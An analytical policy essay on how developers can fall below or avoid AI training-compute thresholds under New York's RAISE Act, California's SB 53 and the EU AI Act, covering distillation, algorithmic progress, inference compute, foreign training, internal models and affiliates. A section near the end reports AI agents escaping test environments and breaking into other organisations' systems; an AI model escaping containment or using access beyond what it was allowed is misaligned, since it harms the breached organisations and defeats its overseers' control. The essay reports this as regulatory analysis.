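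The clause gives an uncertain result for the worked example. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, training the teacher would cost $126 million to $253 million, enough to make it a frontier model, and training the student would cost $3.2 million to $6.3 million. Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices, so the $10 million or more spent on generating data probably would not have counted. The student would have been a frontier model if the average price was above about $2.37 per chip-hour.

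A developer could also have used other limits in the clause's wording. The clause applied only to students of models that met the main definition, so a developer could have avoided it by distilling its teacher into a medium-sized model and using that model to train the one it planned to sell. The clause arguably also excluded students noticeably weaker than their teachers. It arguably excluded models trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's scores too, since reinforcement learning is not normally considered supervised learning.

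The clause was still in the act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She wrote at the time that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

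The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new article omits the distillation clause and both cost figures. As in California, the total now includes later modifications to a preceding model, but a student that starts from fresh weights is not a modification of its teacher. On the ordinary reading, the student in the example therefore has a total of 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

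New York could still restore some of this by regulation. The amended act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this power as a difference from California's law. The office could probably ask large developers which models they had distilled from their frontier models. A rule that counted the teacher's compute would be riskier, because a court might conclude that the legislature had considered and rejected covering distilled models.

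### California's silence and Curl's proposal

California's SB 53 mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. Its list of what counts toward training compute is open-ended, so the state could argue that generating training data counts too. In the worked example, that would raise the student's total to only 1.3 × 10^25. Counting generation will rarely take a student past 10^26 unless the developer discards most of the teacher's output, so whether a student reaches that level depends mainly on whether the teacher's training is counted.

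Leaving it out does not free the developer in the example from the law, since its teacher is a frontier model. But the developer can release the student without the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model, even if customers only ever use the student. (A teacher that never leaves the company raises problems of its own.)

Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by distilling a larger teacher model into a small one with frontier capabilities. He suggests that California's Department of Technology may need to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, which in practice means recommending that the legislature make this change. He concedes that this blurs the line between models.

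The proposal would cover the student model in the example, but also far too many others. Training a model with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens from the same teacher would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or around 42 chip-hours costing roughly $100. Adding the teacher's compute would bring the model's total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. New York's $5 million minimum dealt with this problem, and California would need something similar.

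Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's error. This suggests that two equally good teachers would produce equally good students even if one took twice the compute to train, yet Curl's rule would give the students very different compute totals. Because of the capacity gap, a teacher trained with more compute could even produce a weaker student with a higher total.

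Pistillo and Villalobos propose a tenfold cut in thresholds for reused models, which would avoid counting the teacher's compute. Legislators would still have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. With a state threshold of 10^25, the student in the example would be below the threshold without generation, at 3 × 10^24, and above it with generation, at 1.3 × 10^25. New York's original approach seems the most practical of these because it depended on whether the teacher was a frontier model and whether the student met a minimum size, and the teacher's own developer can determine both.

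### Students of another company's model

A developer that distils another company's model (the "teacher") usually can't know how much compute went into the teacher. If the teacher is open-weight, though, the developer runs it on its own chips and can calculate exactly how much compute generating the data takes. Only the teacher's training compute may be secret, and the EU guidelines exempt that.

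If the developer buys text from a rival's closed model, it knows how many tokens it received but not how many active parameters produced them. Suppose it buys 5 trillion tokens for a student like the one in the example and knows only that the teacher has between 10^11 and 10^12 active parameters. Generation took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, so the student's total is between 4 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The European Commission does not exempt operations that another company performed, and it gives no fallback figure like the one for companies that modify a model. The developer must make its best estimate and record its assumptions, and it would prefer to assume a small teacher if its total is near the threshold.

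The regulator may be better informed than the developer. Microsoft's paper notes that, under the draft code of practice, providers would disclose their training compute to the EU's AI Office or national authorities but not to downstream companies. The AI Office could ask the teacher model's provider for the missing figure, if the Act covers that company, but it would first have to learn which model was the teacher. A developer that used a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms would have a strong reason not to disclose this.

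In California, a student model that learns from a rival's teacher model is outside SB 53 unless the student's developer uses more than 10^26 operations in its own training. Curl proposes adding the teacher's training compute to the student's, but he admits that this compute is hard to trace, as it is with open-weight models. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's exact total if it knows that the teacher is above 10^26, because that alone would put the student over the threshold. The teacher's developer could state this in the report it already has to publish with each frontier model. The exact total would matter only for teachers below the threshold, for example when 9 × 10^25 operations of the teacher's training and 2 × 10^25 of the student's would together cross it.

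New York's original clause needed only that kind of information about the teacher, but it would have missed most newcomers because the act's duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled a rival's system for $6.3 million would have had to train about sixteen such students to pass that threshold. The clause would have covered a leading laboratory that distilled its own models or a competitor's, but a small company could have sold an equally capable student without any duties under the act.

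## Better algorithms and more computation at the time of use

Training methods improve after lawmakers set a compute threshold, so a developer can end up below it without splitting, reusing or distilling anything. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute. Developers do both for ordinary commercial reasons, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time even if every developer counts its compute honestly.

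### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs or training procedures. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t FLOP after t years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor, g, of about six. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and less than 10^25 after some 15 months. An older estimate, that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, gives a g of about 2.5, and the same fall takes 30 months.

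| Time since the capability took 10^26 FLOP | At 2.5 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the chip prices and utilisation assumed in earlier examples, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $105 million to $210 million. The last amount in the table, 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, costs roughly $0.5 million to $1 million.

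Ho and colleagues first had to compare models released years apart. This is difficult because the best models soon get nearly every question right on most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one number for capability, and each benchmark has one for difficulty and one for slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ keeps the score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the equation can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The equation uses no information about dates or compute, so researchers can compare the capability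 numbers with each model's training compute and see how much the compute needed for a given capability falls over time.

The scale agrees fairly well with a separate measure of capability, the length of the tasks that models can complete. But the sixfold figure is still rough, because a single number can't fully describe models with different strengths. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images.

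Some of the apparent gain may also come from something other than more efficient training. Many of the scores come from models set to reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. This reasoning raises the score without adding training compute, so it can look like better training. Distillation can have the same effect if nobody counts the teacher model's compute. But outsiders often estimate the training compute of closed models, and if their estimates are too high for recent models, efficiency has risen faster than it appears.

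The rate also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If real methods behave like this, experiments on small models understate the gains near a threshold, and a developer that shrank a large run to get below the threshold would lose part of the benefit.

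Even the slower estimate makes the American threshold look dated. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when President Biden's executive order introduced it in October 2023. A capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP then would take about 5.7 × 10^24 in December 2026 at the slower rate and 3.9 × 10^23 at the faster one, both of which are also below the EU threshold. These figures are extrapolations, since nobody had built such a model in 2023, but the two estimates would have to be badly wrong for 10^26 FLOP to represent the same level of capability as it did then.

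### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan's statement, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), was mainly about which measures developers could use to decide when to slow down. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, gave the compute figure in a post on X. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both statements by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that many of the models took far less than 10^26 operations.

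Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs account for only a small share of research spending on compute.

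Anthropic also published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. 机器之心 reports that the loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It was 0.250 for a model from April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 (the strongest released model), and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. OpenAI's loss also began to fall about 4 to 10 times faster in 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, although a broad index of capability did not speed up as much. The 2025 estimate of sixfold a year may therefore be too low for 2026. But loss also falls with more compute, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods without a compute total for each model.

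Anthropic did not publish those totals, and the word "most" allows for its strongest models to be above the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted one attempt to work out which models are above it. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceed 10^26, that Opus 5.5 probably does too, and that several earlier Opus models do not. Nesov had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations. To fit the disclosure, Nesov changed the assumed number format, chip utilisation and amount of data per parameter, and halved the assumed number of chips. Outside estimates can evidently be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

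The accounting method is also unclear. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training, backslashN reports, but Anthropic did not say how it counted synthetic data, recomputed activations or abandoned runs. In the invented example used earlier to compare counting rules, the broad total was 50% higher than the narrow one. With the same gap, a model at 7 × 10^25 on a narrow count could be above 10^26 on a broad one.

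The disclosure has no clear effect on Anthropic's position in the EU, because a model below 10^26 can still be well above the EU threshold of 10^25. In California, a single model above 10^26 is enough to subject Anthropic to the company-wide duties, but it can release each model below that threshold without the report required for a new frontier model. A newcomer that reached the same capability without ever training a model above 10^26 would gain much more, because it would have no duties under the act.

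On the available evidence, Anthropic's models below 10^26 are a case of threshold drift. Nothing in the disclosure shows that the company kept them there to avoid regulation. Cheaper training is valuable with or without regulation, and a company with one model above the threshold has little to gain by keeping the others below it. Anthropic also published the figure voluntarily while asking lawmakers to lower the threshold. This is some evidence against gaming, but it isn't conclusive, because a company that already has a safety framework and staff to maintain it loses less from a lower threshold than a smaller competitor would.

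A developer could use better algorithms to avoid a threshold. They let it train a better model with the same compute, or an equally good one with less. Competition usually favours the better model, and Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the compute behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. But a developer whose training compute would fall just above a threshold has a reason to use less.

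Suppose a developer has planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If its efficiency improved by a little over 20%, it could get the same model with slightly less than 10^26. That would take between five and six weeks if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and a little over ten if it grows 2.5 times a year. The developer could postpone the run, adopt the improvements made in the meantime and lawfully train the model it wanted. This would lower its computing bill, whereas training in several places would raise it. However, the developer would get its model later and forgo the better one it could have trained by using the improvements at the original scale.

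Kaplan makes a related argument about pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed as a basis for common limits. Once a measure becomes a hard limit, developers can distort it without deliberately cheating. For example, they could change how they end pretraining so that the loss looks worse but the finished product is no weaker. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for high training compute either, but cutting it without weakening the model is harder, because the developer needs either a better method or somewhere else to do the computation.

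### Computation after training

Developers can shift computation to inference, the running of a finished model. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt at a hard problem, and the user runs 100 attempts and keeps the best, the total is 10^18 FLOP. That is 5,000 times as much as the short answer but only a ten-millionth of a training run at the EU threshold. One H100 running at 40% of peak speed would need about 42 minutes for the 100 attempts, although chips often run less efficiently than that when generating text.

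Extra inference can improve a model's results. Longer reasoning lets the model work through a problem and correct mistakes, and repeated attempts give it more chances to find a good answer. Developers also build software around a model so that it can use tools, keep notes and carry out a task in many steps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that such methods have broken the link between training compute and capability at the frontier.

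OpenAI's models give an idea of the gain. GPT-4o usually answered directly, whereas the later models o1 and o3 reasoned at length first. The table gives figures reported by 机器之心 for their pretraining loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. It also includes GPT-4.5, a larger model that does not reason at length before answering.

| Model | Reasons at length before answering | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
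|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the gap between them is 0.51 units, or about 11 months of progress at the frontier's average rate. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on that scale, below o1 (2.28) and the smaller o1-mini (2.16). Epoch AI's short list of models above 10^26 FLOP included GPT-4.5 but neither o1 nor o1-mini. If those estimates are right, the American threshold covers the weakest of the three models but not the other two.

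The published figures don't show how much of the gain in o1 and o3 comes from training and how much from inference. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach both models to reason. The EU guidelines and SB 53 both count that computation as training, but not the computation the models use to answer customers.

Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model used much more inference. These figures are illustrative. The trade-off between training and inference must vary with the task, since repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as it can with much computer code.

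Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI, and found that none of them mentioned inference. California's definition doesn't mention it either. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to generate text counts toward a model's total if the developer trains on that text, but not if the text is generated for a customer to read.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI. Caputo relied partly on growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but the rapid fall in pretraining loss during 2026 contradicts this. The objection to the laws still holds, because developers now also improve models in ways the thresholds don't measure.

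A developer could therefore use inference to avoid a threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to do a task well in 1,000-token answers, and a model of the same size with a tenth of the training can match it by writing ten times as much. The second model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, far below the EU threshold, and saves the developer 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Each answer takes an extra 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, so the developer uses less computation overall until the model has given ten billion answers.

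A chatbot with a billion users could give ten billion answers within days, so its developer would probably prefer to pay for more training. A model that a company uses only for its own research, or that a small team uses to search for security flaws, might never give that many. This form of avoidance therefore costs least for models with few users, which can still do a great deal of harm.

Lawmakers could not fix this by adding all inference to the training total, because the sum would mostly measure a model's popularity. A harmless chatbot with enough users would eventually cross any threshold, while the 100 attempts in the earlier example would add very little to the total. A limit on the computation used for one task would better serve the threshold's purpose, but the developer may not know how much a customer will use. This is especially true if the weights are public, since customers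 can then run the model on their own chips years after release.

Rules on inference would therefore have to apply while people use a model. Ansari examined 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting that use and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

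The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do so by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as developers need less compute to reach that ability. One meant to select the world's most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute. The AI Act leans towards the second purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model could stop counting as high-impact when better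 models appear, even if it can still help someone make a biological weapon.

No single compute threshold can track both a fixed level of capability and the largest training runs for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the EU threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years to keep covering that capability. Compute for a run of that size costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so the heaviest duties would reach universities and very small companies. If the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have to rise to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP over the same two years to keep pace.

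Each year, the California Department of Technology must advise how to keep the state's definitions aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which also suggests a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. Only the legislature can act on this advice. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official list of agency reports, shows no report filed yet for the first deadline, 1 January 2027.

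The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would adopt the states' threshold of 10^26. If Congress passed the draft, the department would find it harder to recommend a lower figure, no matter how much evidence of drift it had collected.

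California's Government Operations Agency published a separate report in November 2026. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), highlights recommendations for state baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. None of these is a new compute threshold. Companies could not avoid duties that apply to every AI company by staying under 10^26, but those duties would also cover companies whose models pose little risk.

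机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. A tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of drift at sixfold a year, or about 30 months at the slower rate, so legislators would soon need to revisit the threshold.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reach start-ups. He has a point if compute is the only test, because a run of that size costs about $11 million to $21 million at the chip prices used above, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. But under SB 53 the heaviest duties also depend on annual revenue above $500 million. If legislators lowered the threshold only for companies above that figure, most start-ups would be unaffected. If they lowered it in the general definition of a frontier model,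 start-ups above 10^25 FLOP would have the lighter duties.

Before lowering the threshold, California would also need to settle whether SB 53 counts the compute used to train another company's model when a developer fine-tunes it. Few open-weight models appear to exceed 10^26 operations, but Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would exceed the lower threshold. A large retailer or bank that fine-tuned it might then be subject to the law's heaviest duties.

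### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. These ranges are 90% confidence intervals. In their forecast, the number of new models above each threshold grows every year, so regulators who planned for today's number would have too few staff.

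Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that developers would use 40% of all AI compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

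Several of these choices may make the forecast too high. The assumed training share is well above what Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's final runs, and their estimate leaves out the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that leading developers have been using less compute per model than outsiders thought. Some models in the forecast would never be sold in the EU, or might not count as general-purpose.

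Other choices lower the forecast. The database includes only notable models, for example those that were widely cited, expensive to train or popular, so it misses many that are well behind the frontier. The forecast also leaves out versions modified by other companies. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own projections, and concludes that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

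The counts so far are inconclusive. Using data from Epoch AI, Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25 in April 2025. CSIS, also citing Epoch AI, gave three above 10^26 and about 18 above 10^25 for May 2026. A cumulative count can't fall, so the lower figure for 10^25 must come from differences in which models each list includes or from revised estimates. The number above 10^26 hardly changed in a year, and reaching even the lower end of the forecast for that threshold would require much faster growth.

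The forecast does not include gaming either. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that regulation could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold. If many developers stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, there would be fewer regulated models than forecast, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that few capable models existed.

One developer may release several models a year, so even the 306 models at the top of the range might come from a few dozen companies, each of which can reuse much of its safety framework. That weakens the argument that a threshold of 10^25 would be unmanageable, although each model in the EU's upper tier still needs its own evaluation.

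Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They forecast that this rule would cover a stable median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and the duties would continue to apply to the most compute-intensive models.

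But a moving threshold makes drift worse. The threshold would rise four- to fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold, so the ratio between them would grow 24- to 30-fold each year. A capability that only the largest run could reach would fall below the threshold after eight or nine months, instead of 15 with a fixed threshold. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run to tell whether their own models were covered. That run is usually a competitor's, and the competitor may not publish its size.

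## Training in other countries and through related companies

A developer can train a model in a country that has no threshold, keep the finished model off a particular market, or have one subsidiary train the model and another sell it. These moves don't change the number of operations used to train the model, but some change whether anyone has a legal duty for it, and others make the operations harder for a regulator to count.

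### What ties each rule to a territory

The EU AI Act applies to a model once somebody supplies it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the supplier has a provider's duties wherever it is based and wherever the model was trained. A model reaches the market when people in the EU can first download it, call it through an online interface, use it in a chatbot or app, or run a copy on their own machines. Most providers based outside the EU must first appoint a representative there.

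Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can demand information from industry, so it reached only companies subject to US jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule of September 2024 would have covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated abroad seems to have fallen outside the draft, which the department never finalised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the order also provided for American cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities. A foreign developer that rented American chips might therefore have come to the government's attention through its supplier.

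California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. Its definitions don't require the developer to have chips, staff or customers in California, so in practice its reach depends on how far the state's power extends. A California court needs some connection between the company and the state before it can hear a case, and the US Constitution restricts state laws that burden commerce elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. But that ban covered only sales in California, so a developer that trained in Texas and had no business in California would have a better objection than the pork producers did.

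### Moving the chips

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. The total is the same in all four arrangements below.

| Arrangement | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad, sells at home | Duties apply | Duties apply | No sales |
| Trains half in each of two countries | Duties apply | Duties apply | Little if the halves run in succession; efficiency if they run together |
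| Keeps the model for internal use | Duties may disappear | Company-wide duties remain; no release report | Sales of the model |
| Uses separate affiliates to train, own and sell | Duties apply to one of them | Revenue is combined; compute may not be | Little beyond simpler contracts and accounts |

Training a model abroad gives a developer no legal advantage in the EU if it sells the model there, but it can help the developer in practice because the data centre's records and staff are outside the regulator's territory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking reported compute, so a regulator already depends on the developer's figures.

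Selling through an intermediary can shift the duties to another company. If a developer supplies its model outside the EU and the customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from then on. The developer is the provider unless it has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the customer becomes the provider.

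The customer would then have to notify the Commission of a compute total that it might not know, and assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train. The guidelines don't provide a substitute figure for the customer to use, as they do for companies that modify a model. The rule still keeps somebody responsible, and it gives the customer a strong reason to demand the compute total before launching in the EU. The developer loses direct access to the EU market and any customers unwilling to take on its duties.

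Dividing the training between two countries doesn't help a developer that reports honestly. If it performs 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each, the model's total is still 1.2 × 10^26 under both laws. If companies from several countries train a model jointly, the European Commission would usually treat the project's coordinator as the provider, so the partners can't each report only their own share.

But a regulator that could see the data centres in only one country would find 6 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. Seferis and Fist's proposed cloud-monitoring method would need records from both countries to add the halves together. Splitting a training run across a border therefore mainly helps a developer evade the rules, and it works best where the two governments don't exchange information.

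### Models that stay inside the company

A company that keeps a model for internal use can avoid all the EU duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its definition of a provider covers only companies that place a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because lawmakers had finished products in mind and the most powerful models may still be in internal testing.

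According to the European Commission, internal use also puts a model on the market if the use is essential to something the company supplies to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used its unreleased model to screen job applicants in Germany would probably meet the second condition. A company that used it only to test ideas for new training methods would probably meet neither.

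Many uses fall between these. An internal model might write much of the code behind a chatbot sold in the EU, or generate the training data for a smaller model that the company sells. The company could argue that the internal model was not essential to the chatbot because its engineers could have written the code themselves. That argument is harder to make about training data if most of the smaller model's ability comes from the larger one. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

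The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so an internal version of a released model is arguably on the market already, even if customers never see it. The exclusion is therefore most useful to a developer whose internal model has its own pretraining run.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume in-house models are out of scope, and considers the question especially important where AI systems help to build their successors. Developers used to give up most of a model's value by keeping it internal. But a model that speeds up its owner's research can be worth its cost without any customers, and the company can sell a weaker model in the meantime.

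Under California's law, a developer avoids fewer duties by not releasing a model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training the model, whether or not it releases it. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, its safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks. Not releasing the model spares it only the report required when a new model is released. A smaller developer does not need a framework or have to send summaries, so if it does not release its model, it could have few duties except reporting serious incidents.

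The text of Illinois's law goes a little further. Huxiu reports that it applies to companies that develop models as well as those that deploy them, but that the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Regulators would learn about earlier stages only indirectly, through internal-use risk assessments and the yearly audit.

### The dispute over escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Andrš notes that in OpenAI's case, a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed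 role.

The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in its first requests to leading providers, the office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act applies to such models.

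Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

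The official's test is hard to find in the Act's wording. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, whereas placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and breaking into another company's servers is not supply. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the separate exclusion for research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission. But that limit seems to apply to trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they had planned no such trial.

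The Commission has a stronger argument for models that a company intends to release. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two-week notification rule supports this reading, because the deadline can fall months before release and would have little purpose if no duties could apply before the model reached the market. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

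A developer could exploit the remaining uncertainty by leaving its release plans open. If it has not decided whether to sell a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it can argue that the model is still a research project and does not yet have a provider. The Commission would need internal plans, budgets or customer contracts to show otherwise. Even the Commission's stronger argument may fail for a model that the developer never intends to sell.

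Incident reporting has the same problem. Soares reports that the Commission faulted OpenAI for not reporting an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A ruling on that theory would matter beyond cases of escaped agents, because it would help determine whether a developer can train a model above the threshold without telling anyone,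 as long as it doesn't sell the result.

The remedies are also weaker for internal models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists restrictions on market access among the Commission's new powers, but such a restriction would not harm a developer that was not selling the model. A fine would still penalize the company if it counted as a provider.

### Affiliates and the revenue test

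Under SB 53, a company can't escape the law's heaviest duties by moving revenue to a sister company. Those duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

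Suppose one company in a group trains models and earns $40 million, another sells them and earns $450 million, and their parent earns $120 million from other business. None earns more than $500 million alone, but their combined revenue is $610 million, so the training company is a large frontier developer. Transferring the model's weights to a holding company would not change this, because the definition depends on who trained the model, not who owns it.

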